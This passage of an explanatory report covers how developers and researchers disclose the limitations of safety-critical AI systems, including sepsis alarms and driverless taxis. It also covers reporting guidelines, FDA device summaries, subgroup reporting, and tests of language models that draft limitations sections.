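The dialysis result shows a limit of the study and a limit of the system. The study had only 40 dialysis patients, so the alarm's true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The limit of the system is that it probably misses about half of them or more. Testing another 400 patients would narrow the range but would not reduce the share that the alarm misses.

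The driving research by Jeon and colleagues also has both kinds of limits. Leaving out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses cut the data from more than 400,000 recorded scenes to about 90,000, and it limits what the study can show about city driving. The networks' late predictions of nearby vehicles are a limit of the networks themselves.

Reviewers and other researchers mainly need to know the limits of the study so they can judge whether its claims are justified. A nurse needs to know only the limits of the system that affect what she does on a shift. A hospital's buyers and a regulator need to know both, because the system should be tested if nobody has tried it on a group of patients, but a different method is needed if it is known to fail for that group.

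### REAL ML and the interviews behind it

REAL ML is a set of written exercises that help researchers find and describe the limitations of their own work. Smith and colleagues developed it with 30 researchers. They first interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, each of whom worked through one of their own papers. Six experts in neighbouring fields, such as psychology and research ethics, then criticised the exercises. Finally, four more machine learning researchers, working alone, applied a near-final version to papers they had not yet submitted.

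Before seeing the exercises, many participants thought of limitations only as a lack of generalisability or robustness. More than half raised the fear that disclosing limitations would lead reviewers to reject a paper. One deliberately mentioned only a few, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another left out limitations that could harm society, because other papers did not discuss them. Advisers had told two junior researchers that they listed too many limitations.

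Participants also disagreed about whether authors should mention what they had not tested. One wanted every "I don't know" made explicit. Another objected that speculative warnings can last for decades and cause needless distress, as some advice to pregnant women has. Authors can avoid much of this problem by stating that a group is untested without suggesting that it is in danger.

The exercises have four steps. Researchers first list possible sources of limitations, such as too little time, a failed experiment or a decision about which data to use. They then write down each limitation and its type. Next, they consider what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know. Finally, they draft the text. The first two steps take about 45 minutes and the others at least another hour. Smith and colleagues found that the order mattered, because participants who saw the list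 of types first kept too close to its examples.

The list has seven types. The examples below come from cases discussed earlier.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to the real problem | A sepsis model learns when doctors start treatment instead of when sepsis begins |
| Generalisability | Researchers trained object detectors only on clear daytime images |
| Robustness | A sepsis model's AUROC falls sharply when researchers score every prediction instead of every stay |
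| Reproducibility | The authors of a paper do not share their code |
| Resource requirements | An ensemble of large networks puts a heavy load on a car's computer |
| Value tensions | A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases |
| Vulnerability to mistakes and misuse | A nurse reads a missing score as a low risk |

All four researchers who used the REAL ML exercises on their own agreed that they felt better prepared to write about the limitations of their work. This is weak evidence, because they were colleagues or close collaborators of the developers, and nobody measured whether readers understood their papers better. The exercises also leave authors to judge how serious each limitation is. One participant said researchers regularly asked for a "Richter scale" of severity. The exercises are therefore more useful for finding limitations than for deciding what a hospital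 should do about them.

### Checklists for papers and models

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist, on which authors must say whether they discuss the limitations of their work. The guidelines encourage them to state strong assumptions and what would happen if these were false, how many datasets and runs they used, and what affects performance, such as poor light for facial recognition. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which addresses the main fear in the REAL ML interviews. However, answering "no" is not generally grounds for rejection, and authors who answer "yes" need only point to the relevant section.

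A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model rather than a paper. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to cover a model's version, intended and unsuitable uses, data, and results for different groups and conditions. They suit hospitals and developers who build on another company's model, since these users may never read the original research.

Medicine has separate reporting guidelines for different kinds of study. Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* that these guidelines are not interchangeable and that a study with several aims may need more than one.

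**TRIPOD+AI** is for studies that develop or test a prediction model, such as a sepsis alarm. Authors should define the outcome, explain how they handled any treatment patients received, and describe how the test data differ from the training data. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. Under the unusually specific item on limitations, they should discuss problems such as missing data or an unrepresentative sample, and how these affect bias, statistical uncertainty and generalisability.

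**STARD-AI** is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as how well software detects pneumonia on X-rays. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) report in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* that more than 240 people helped to develop it. Eighteen of its items are new or modified from an older guideline. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should distinguish cut-offs chosen in advance from exploratory ones and explain how they handled indeterminate results. They should also report whether the distribution of the disease in their data matches its distribution among the intended patients. This item would expose the problem with testing a skin classifier only on lesions that doctors found suspicious enough to biopsy.

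**CONSORT-AI** makes 14 additions to the general reporting guideline for randomised trials, for use when the intervention involves AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Authors should give the version of the algorithm, the expertise its users need, and an analysis of its errors or a reason for not doing one. The item on poor-quality or missing inputs first received 77% of the experts' votes, below the required 80%, then 97% after it was reworded. Liu and colleagues added nothing to the general guideline's item on limitations. They also excluded systems that keep learning during use, because they knew of no tangible examples in health care at the time.

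**PROBAST+AI**, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), is a tool for judging prediction models and the studies behind them. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about the risk of bias in how they tested it. Readers need to judge the study as well as have a full report of it, because researchers can describe a badly designed test completely and honestly.

The table compares what authors have to report under the four documents that they fill in about a particular model, test or trial.

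| | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CONSORT-AI | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results for subgroups | Yes | If the authors analysed them | Encouraged | Yes |
| Poor or missing inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No specific item |
| Upper limit on harm too rare to observe | No | No | No | No |
| When the evidence expires | No | No | No | No |
| What should stop use | No | No | For the trial only | No |

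The last three gaps are understandable in a paper about a finished study, but a hospital may use the system for years afterwards. The medical checklists also usually record only the page on which authors covered each item, so a sentence such as "our results may not generalise" is enough to complete an item.

### Ten items for safety-critical use

The failures described in earlier sections suggest ten things that a limitations statement should cover.

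| Item | Failure that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended population and conditions | Waymo's broad operating limits included roadworks by default |
| 2. Differences between source and target | An X-ray model learned to recognise the hospital |
| 3. Untested or failing subgroups | SMIRK's filter rejected images of a road worker |
| 4. Assumptions behind any adaptation | Feature alignment lowered accuracy when the proportions of the labels differed |
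| 5. Threshold and calibration | Four health systems needed different thresholds for the same sensitivity |
| 6. Uncertainty about rare harms | Millions of miles without a death can be too few to show a low death rate |
| 7. Behaviour outside the limits | A taxi slowed down for floodwater but did not stop |
| 8. Dependence on users | People using a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone |
| 9. Version and expiry | One software release led taxis to pass stopped school buses |
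| 10. What observation should stop use | School-bus incidents continued after the correction |

Each entry should give the evidence, the likely direction and size of the error, the consequence for the user, and the action to take. For a sepsis alarm, "Performance may vary in dialysis patients" is too vague, because it could mean that the alarm misses more cases or that it gives more false alarms. A clearer entry would say, "The alarm probably misses about half or more of septic dialysis patients, so use the standard early-warning score instead." If the developers don't know the direction of an error, they should say so.

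**Differences between source and target** need a specific description, not just a remark about generalisability. Barioni and colleagues distinguish a model's performance on independent data, on other scanners, in new clinical environments and with a different range of patients. A hospital that has just bought a new scanner needs to know how the model performs on other scanners, which a test at another hospital with the same scanner would not show.

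For each **subgroup**, a limitations statement should give the number of cases as well as the number of patients. In December 2024, the STANDING Together initiative recommended that medical AI datasets represent the diversity of the people the technology will serve (Digital Health, *Recommendations published to tackle bias in medical AI tech*, 2024). But a group can be represented in the data and still have too few cases to estimate sensitivity reliably. Suppose a test includes five pregnant women with sepsis and the alarm catches all of them. The reported sensitivity would be 100%, but by the exact calculation behind the rule of three, the true sensitivity could be as low as 55%, because an alarm with that sensitivity would still catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

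**Assumptions behind an adaptation** should come with the results of checking them. If a hospital has corrected predicted risks for a lower prevalence, the statement should explain that this works only if the disease looks the same in the new patients' data. In the earlier example of a new scanner, more false positives made the disease seem more common than it was, so the corrected risks were too high. The statement should warn that this is likely to lead to unnecessary tests, and recommend checking the correction again whenever the equipment changes.

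**The rule for stopping** should specify a number, so that developers can calculate how well it will work. Suppose an alarm had a sensitivity of 60% in its trial, and the hospital will suspend it if it catches fewer than 50 of 100 consecutive septic patients. If the sensitivity is still 60%, the hospital has about a 2% chance of suspending the alarm by mistake. If the sensitivity has fallen to 45%, the rule has about an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

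A large hospital that sees 100 septic patients a month would apply this rule 12 times a year, and the chance of at least one mistaken suspension would rise to about 18%. Suspension should therefore lead to a quick review rather than automatic withdrawal. A small hospital would wait too long for each result, so its rule should also include a faster signal, such as the share of patients without a score.

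### A statement for a sepsis alarm

A typical vague statement for a hospital sepsis alarm might be: "We studied patients at a single centre, so our results may not generalise. Clinicians should always use their own judgement." A hospital could not use this statement to choose a threshold, exclude a patient or decide when to test the alarm again, although both sentences are reasonable and would probably satisfy a checklist.

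A useful statement would start by identifying the system and the evidence. With invented figures, it might read as follows.

*Version 3.1, with an alarm threshold of 20, for adults on general wards who are neither pregnant nor on dialysis. In a six-month silent trial at one city hospital, the alarm caught 360 of 600 septic patients (60%) and falsely flagged 10% of the other 19,400. This statement expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the software, the laboratory system or the definition of sepsis changes. Suspend the alarm if it catches fewer than 50 of 100 consecutive septic patients.*

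The main limitations would follow in a table.

| Limitation | Evidence | Likely error | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis may be rarer elsewhere | 3% of stays in the trial involved sepsis | At 1%, about 18 alarms for each correct one, instead of 6 | Staff may stop responding | The hospital runs its own silent trial before use |
| Patients on dialysis | The alarm caught 16 of 40 cases | Sensitivity of 26–55%, against about 61% in other patients | Late treatment | Nurses use the standard early-warning score |
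| Pregnant patients | The alarm caught 5 of 5 cases | Sensitivity could be as low as 55% | False reassurance | Nurses use the maternity ward's usual checks |
| No blood count in the past 24 hours | 48 of the 600 septic patients | No score; the trial counted these cases as missed | Staff may read a blank as low risk | The screen shows "no score" and nurses use the standard score |
| Unknown response by staff | The trial hid the alarms | Any benefit to patients is unknown | Extra work without faster treatment | The hospital checks the response to 50 alarms a month |
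| Rare serious harm | None in 1,500 later stays with live alarms | Up to 1 in 500 stays | Up to 80 patients a year at this hospital | Staff report any suspected case the same day |

The last row uses the rule of three. Its figure of 80 is an upper limit for a hospital with 40,000 stays a year, not a prediction, and it assumes that staff would have noticed any harm. The calculation excludes the 20,000 stays in the silent trial because hidden alarms could not have harmed anyone.

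This statement covers an alarm that has not been adapted to another hospital. A hospital that recalibrates the scores or changes the threshold should add a row describing the local data it used and treat the published sensitivity as out of date.

### A statement for a driverless taxi

A vague statement for a taxi might be: "The vehicle may have difficulty in unusual road conditions, including construction zones." Road crews reading this would not know what the car might do, and the operator would not know where to stop driving. A useful entry might look like this, again with invented figures.

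*Release 8.2 sometimes enters freeway lanes that crews have closed with cones. In supervised tests, it did so at 2 of 150 closures after dark and at none of 250 in daylight. The true rate after dark could be as high as 5%. If the fleet met 20 closures a night, that would mean about one entry a night, and a car could hit a worker. The operator will keep driverless cars off freeways after dark until a later release passes the same tests. A car that detects cones beside its lane will slow down and contact remote staff, who can also take calls from road crews. The operator will suspend all freeway service if a car enters a closed lane in daylight. These figures do not apply to any other release.*

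A regulator who knows the number of encounters can challenge the decision to continue driving by day. With no failures at 250 closures, the true daytime failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, if the fleet met 20 closures a day, it might enter a closed lane about every four days. A regulator could reasonably decide that 250 closures are too few and require more tests before daytime driving continues.

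The operator should also state how many separate roadworks the tests covered, because 150 encounters at the same 12 sites would provide much less evidence than encounters at 150 different sites.

The regulator should get the whole entry. Road crews need the number to call and a description of how the car behaves near cones. Passengers need to know only that the service avoids freeways after dark, since they cannot correct the car's driving.

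### Objections to fuller disclosure

The simplest objection is that nobody reads long lists. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of reporting guidelines, notes that the length of STARD-AI may discourage authors from using it. A busy nurse has even less time. Developers can give each reader a different amount of detail. A nurse might see only "no score: blood count missing" on the screen, while the hospital's safety committee gets the full table and the trial data. Smith and colleagues similarly advise authors who are short of space to start with the limitations that most affect their findings and move the rest to an appendix.

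Better still, the software can enforce some limits itself, for example by withholding the score when the record shows that a patient is on dialysis.

Another objection is that disclosure shifts the blame to users. A supplier that has warned a hospital to "use clinical judgement" may try to hold a nurse responsible when the alarm fails. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that human review can be nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They add that people may come to rely on a system after many satisfactory uses, while serious failures are too rare to correct their trust. The paper is a perspective with no new measurements, but its argument fits a ward where most low scores turn out to be right.

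A limitations statement should not include warnings that users cannot follow. It should name who will take each action, and that person should have the time and authority to do so. Developers should also explain why they are relying on a warning instead of fixing the fault or restricting use. A specific statement can also protect users. Liu and colleagues point out that when a trial report poorly describes how people interacted with the software, it may be unclear whether an error came from the software or from someone departing from the instructions. If the supplier has stated that the alarm misses about half or more of dialysis patients with sepsis, it is harder to blame a nurse when it doesn't sound.

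Researchers who cannot foresee every use of a general method can still report their assumptions, their datasets and the conditions in which the method failed. Under the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, someone who develops a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks does not have to mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster. But this exemption concerns effects on society, which the checklist treats separately from limitations.

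For example, a paper on a feature alignment method can report that the method lowers accuracy when label proportions differ between source and target, and by how much in the experiments. Even if the inventor didn't know that a hospital would use the method on X-rays, a developer there can then compare the prevalence of pneumonia at the source and target sites before using it.

It is reasonable to expect a more detailed limitations statement when authors have a use in mind. NeurIPS now has a "Use-Inspired" category for papers whose main contribution is designed around a specific real-world application. Authors who present a method as a way to detect sepsis should be able to describe the patients, the threshold and the likely errors. The developer or hospital that puts a product into use still has to write the final statement, because only they know the version, the local patients and how staff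 will respond to an alarm.

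## What authors and manufacturers disclose in practice

Published limitations statements are usually much shorter and vaguer than the examples above. A conference can get almost every author to write something about limitations by requiring it, but it is harder to get them to specify which patients a system fails on or how often.

### 16,067 limitations sections

The largest body of evidence comes from research on language processing. Two of the field's main conferences made a limitations section compulsory, EMNLP in late 2022 and ACL in 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,067 limitations sections from papers published between 2020 and 2025.

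The researchers used one language model to split each section into short statements and another to label each statement, for example as a "scope limitation" or as "future work". The second model could propose new labels, which the researchers reviewed before adding, and the list grew from 25 labels to 50. To check the method, the researchers labelled 150 sections by hand. The model's labels matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's, but that agreement was only moderate (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between labels mean little.

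EMNLP 2022 was the first conference to require a limitations section. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had one. At EMNLP 2022, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, only 45 had no paragraph on limitations anywhere.

The sections stayed short, with a median length that settled between 138 and 150 words, while the average number of different limitations rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025. That leaves fewer than 50 words for each limitation. The invented taxi entry above uses about 130 words for one limitation because it gives the test results, the likely harm and the operator's response.

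The share of limitations sections with a scope limitation, such as having tested only one size of model, rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Statements about weaknesses in the method became less common after 2021. A scope limitation is easy for an author to admit, and readers learn from it where the evidence ends, but not whether the method fails beyond that point. The new rule may not have caused this change, because large language models spread through the field at the same time. The early figures also cover only the few authors who volunteered a section, while the later ones cover all authors.

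Thaeprasit and colleagues then compared 29 research areas across 40 types of limitation. Only 32 of the 1,160 pairings (about 3%) differed significantly from the field average. They interpret this as a sign that authors report limitations in much the same way across the field, but the test is too strict to support that fully. With so many comparisons, a pairing had to reach a p-value of about 0.00004, which is nearly impossible for a rare limitation in a small research area. The significant differences make sense, such as papers on summarisation mentioning their reliance on automatic scoring 3.3 times as often as expected.

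In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a limitations section that stated no limitation. The researchers found that some of these sections mentioned only future work. For example, an author might write that other languages remain to be explored without saying that the study covered only two. A reader in a hurry could mistake this for a plan to extend a method that already works.

This is indirect evidence for medicine and transport, because most of these papers present methods or experiments rather than products, their readers are other researchers, and a mistake seldom injures anyone. A medical device company writes for a regulator, its customers and possibly a court. The study does show that a compulsory section can quickly become universal while remaining brief.

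### Public summaries of AI medical devices

When the FDA clears a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% gave no study design and 95.5% gave no demographic data. Only 6.1% named any possible risk to health, such as a false negative or a user misreading the result.

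Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, did a similar count for the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The table shows how many summaries included each kind of information.

| Information in the summary | Cleared 1995–2023 | Authorised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Specificity | 22.0% | 29.2% |
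| Race or ethnicity of the patients tested | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Sex of the patients tested | Not counted separately | 43.5% |
| Possible risks to health | 6.1% | Not counted |
| Plan for future changes | Not counted | 16.7% |

Almarie and colleagues state in their abstract that 15.5% of the devices "provided demographic data", but this figure covers only race and ethnicity. The share is 45.8% if sex is also counted. The 4.5% in the earlier study is best compared with the 15.5%, because Lin and colleagues classified all 31 devices that make up the 4.5% by the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities. Reporting has therefore improved, but about five in six summaries still don't give race or ethnicity.

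Manufacturers may have given the FDA information that the summaries omit, and the instructions for use may contain additional warnings. Some measures also don't apply to every device, such as sensitivity for software that only sharpens scans. The low figure for health risks is harder to excuse, because any device can fail. By November 2024, the FDA had received 489 reports of problems with 36 of the 691 devices. They described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

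The route to market seems to affect what manufacturers disclose. Manufacturers bring most devices to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the summaries for these devices, 73% gave no safety assessment results. For devices of a new type, which go through a separate review, the figure was 45%, but there were only 20 such devices.

In 2021 the FDA recommended greater transparency and more monitoring for safety and bias. Among devices cleared from then on, 19.3% had some assessment of bias, up from 2.5%. But the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, and Lin and colleagues found no change in how often summaries named health risks. The compulsory limitations section in language processing papers had a much larger and faster effect on whether authors wrote anything than the FDA's recommendation did.

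Change control plans are voluntary, and the FDA published its final guidance on them only at the end of 2024, so the 16.7% figure is not a failure of disclosure in the same sense. The plans were less common in radiology, where 15 of 125 devices had one (12%), than in all other specialties together, where 13 of 43 did (30%). A hospital that buys a device without a plan should ask how the manufacturer intends to handle updates.

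### Results for subgroups in radiology

A hospital can also look for published studies of a product. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. More than half of the products had only one study. Of the 545 studies, 392 reported how many patients belonged to groups defined by sex, age or race. Only 77 also reported the product's performance in those groups, and eight did so for race or ethnicity.

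An overall result leaves a lot of room for a hidden failure. If a product has an overall sensitivity S and a group makes up a share x of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is what happens if every missed case belongs to the group. Walston and colleagues apply the formula to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. If women make up 47% of the cases, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. If a minority makes up 14% of the cases, the product could miss all of them. Such extreme results are unlikely, but the overall figure can't rule them out.

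Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results for subgroups. Sponsorship by the manufacturer was not significantly associated with subgroup reporting either, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out sponsorship halving the odds or nearly doubling them.

### Adherence to TRIPOD+AI

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) lists 52 sub-items for studies of prediction models to report. Authors report limitations far more often than most of the other items.

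Salama, Godinich and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, reviewed 28 studies of cancer patients. On average, the studies met 60% of the checklist. All 28 discussed their limitations, but all 28 also had a high risk of bias because of their data analysis, so discussing limitations did not indicate that a study was sound.

The same review reports that only four of the 28 studies met an item on "generalizability or external validation". It also counts 17 of the 28 as externally validated, so the figure of four must measure something else. The figure may not show that authors admit to limitations in general while avoiding the most important one. The limitations item, as reproduced in a completed *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, covers limitations "and their effects on bias, statistical uncertainty, and generalizability", so a study that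 fully met it would have discussed generalisability. Salama and colleagues probably counted any study that mentioned a limitation as meeting the item.

Stricter scoring gives lower totals but a similar pattern. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, counted an item as met only if a study covered every part of it. The 22 machine learning studies they scored met 28.4% of the items on average, but 19 of the 22 met the one on limitations. None met the item on how users should handle poor or missing inputs. None fully met the item on performance, which asks for confidence intervals and results for key subgroups. All 22 studies appeared before the checklist, so the scores show how far older papers fall short of the current standard and don't measure how well authors follow it.

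Other reviews also suggest that authors describe what they did more fully than where it might fail. Mazza and colleagues found that 64 of the 75 studies of intensive care patients with sepsis reported an AUROC, but only 38 reported calibration in any form. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies in which models read breast cancer pathology reports, found that all nine described which patients were eligible, but six did not mention fairness.

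A guideline may also be slow to change habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes a check of joint replacement abstracts from two 18-month periods. Nearly all named their performance measures, but fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval, and this share did not rise from the first period to the second.

### Driverless taxis and model cards

Waymo's disclosures about its operating limits depend largely on what regulators require. Its recall reports are much more specific than its letter to California's utilities commission, which describes broad limits. But Waymo filed these reports after its cars had made the errors on public roads, so a pedestrian or a school district could not have used them to avoid the first incidents.

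A company or researcher can usually publish a model for download without anyone else reviewing its model card, so the limitations field may be empty or contain a sentence that would fit any model. A hospital should treat an empty field as missing information, not as a sign that the developer looked for limitations and found none.

### Why authors and companies leave things out

Fear of rejection, which more than half of the researchers in the REAL ML interviews raised, is the best-documented cause among researchers. The order of statements in the language-processing papers fits this account. Thaeprasit and colleagues examined the statements just before and after each limitation, excluding other limitations. Strong results made up 17.5% of the statements just before a limitation, compared with 11.8% when the researchers shuffled the statements at random. Future work made up 40.2% of the statements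 just after a limitation, compared with 32.8% by chance. Authors may be softening bad news, but the order alone can't show their motive.

A compulsory limitations section should reduce this fear a little, because having one no longer makes a paper stand out. Authors still benefit from choosing harmless limitations to report.

Peer reviewers find many weaknesses that authors don't mention. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) draws on 2,700 papers from the NeurIPS conference and their public reviews. The average paper stated six or seven limitations, and the reviews added another 10 to 12. Authors may have hidden or overlooked some of these, disagreed with the reviewer about others, or fixed the problem before publication.

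Many authors don't know how their system performs in a particular group. The median sample in the device summaries was 300 people. If 10% had the disease and half of those were women, the study would include 15 women with the disease. A product that caught 12 of the 15 would have a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the true value could be from about 55% to 93%. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs 139 confirmed tuberculosis cases of each sex to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study would need about 2,800 patients. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may have been too small. Not knowing explains why a figure is missing, but the authors could still state that they had too few cases to calculate one.

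Trade secrecy can explain why a company withholds its training data or model design, since a competitor could copy them. It is a weaker reason to withhold the number of patients in a test or the sensitivity among women, because these figures would not help a competitor build a product, although they might help it sell one. Commercial secrecy is also not the only reason for missing information. Salama and colleagues reviewed 28 published research papers, rather than product documents, and none shared its code.

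A broad warning may look like the safest choice to a company worried about liability. If the company states that its alarm misses half of septic patients on dialysis, a lawyer can later use the statement to show that it knew of the fault, but if it says nothing, the lawyer can argue that it failed to warn. Regulators could weaken the incentive to be vague by requiring specific figures from every manufacturer.

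### Whether disclosure changes decisions

Disclosure protects patients only if somebody acts on it, and publishing a serious weakness does not guarantee that anyone will. Four years after the University of Michigan published poor results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version. Some may have tested it on their own patients and found it useful, and others may have lacked the staff or data to train its replacement.

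Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reported adverse events (39%), compared with 26 of the other 655 (4%). This does not prove that the reports led to the recalls, because a serious fault can cause both.

A randomised experiment could measure how the wording of a disclosure affects clinicians. Researchers could give half of a group of doctors a vague statement about a sepsis alarm and the other half a specific one, then show each doctor a written case of a dialysis patient with worrying symptoms and a low score, and count how many investigated further. If 50% did so after the vague statement and 70% after the specific one, about 90 doctors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would cost far less than a trial that measures deaths, and a manufacturer could run it before printing the instructions. However,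 the result would apply to a written case, and a doctor on a busy ward may not remember the statement.

The same design would show whether reviewers mark authors down for disclosing limitations. A conference could send some reviewers a paper with a detailed limitations section and others the same paper with a vague one, then compare their scores. If the scores were similar, authors would have much less reason to withhold limitations they know about.

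### Tools that draft limitations

Language models can read a paper and suggest limitations that its authors missed. To test this, researchers remove the limitations section, ask a model to list the paper's limitations, and use another model to count how many of the known limitations the list covers.

For the NeurIPS papers, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori took the known limitations from both authors and reviewers. They compared a single prompt with a system that gives several copies of a model different jobs. One copy looks for limitations stated elsewhere in the paper, one looks for flaws in the method, and one acts as a peer reviewer. The version built on GPT-4o mini has a fourth copy that draws on related papers. Another copy then merges the results.

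| Model | Known limitations covered, single prompt | Known limitations covered, several copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 64.9% |

The best systems therefore missed about a third of the known limitations. They also suggested many others, and only 37% of the Llama system's statements matched a known limitation. Some of the rest may have been valid points that neither authors nor reviewers had made, but an author would have to check each one. Asking the model to improve its list after feedback raised the share of matching statements to 45% but lowered coverage of the known limitations from 66.5% to 53.8%.

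An earlier study, *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025), had a similar problem with unmatched suggestions. On papers from the ACL conference, GPT-3.5 covered 77% of the limitations the authors had stated, and 47% of its statements matched one of them. This test left out the reviewers' criticisms, so the higher coverage does not mean that GPT-3.5 was the better tool.

Two people checked the judging model on 100 pairs of limitations and agreed with it on 98% and 95% of them. But the model only assessed whether two statements were similar, so a general remark about small samples might count as a match for a precise statement about five pregnant patients. Coverage therefore probably overstates how useful the drafts are.

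The models in these tests are now old and small, and current ones would probably do better. A good drafting tool might have flagged that the SMIRK developers' log of weaknesses left out the road worker, because their published results showed the problem. If nobody recorded which patients were on dialysis, no tool can determine from the paper how an alarm performs for them, though it can flag that the group is missing.

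Drafting tools could also make vague statements more common, since an author can now fill a required section in seconds. Developers will get more from such a tool if they run it on the study plan, while they can still recruit the missing patients or record the missing information. Someone who knows the data should then check each suggestion and add the figures.
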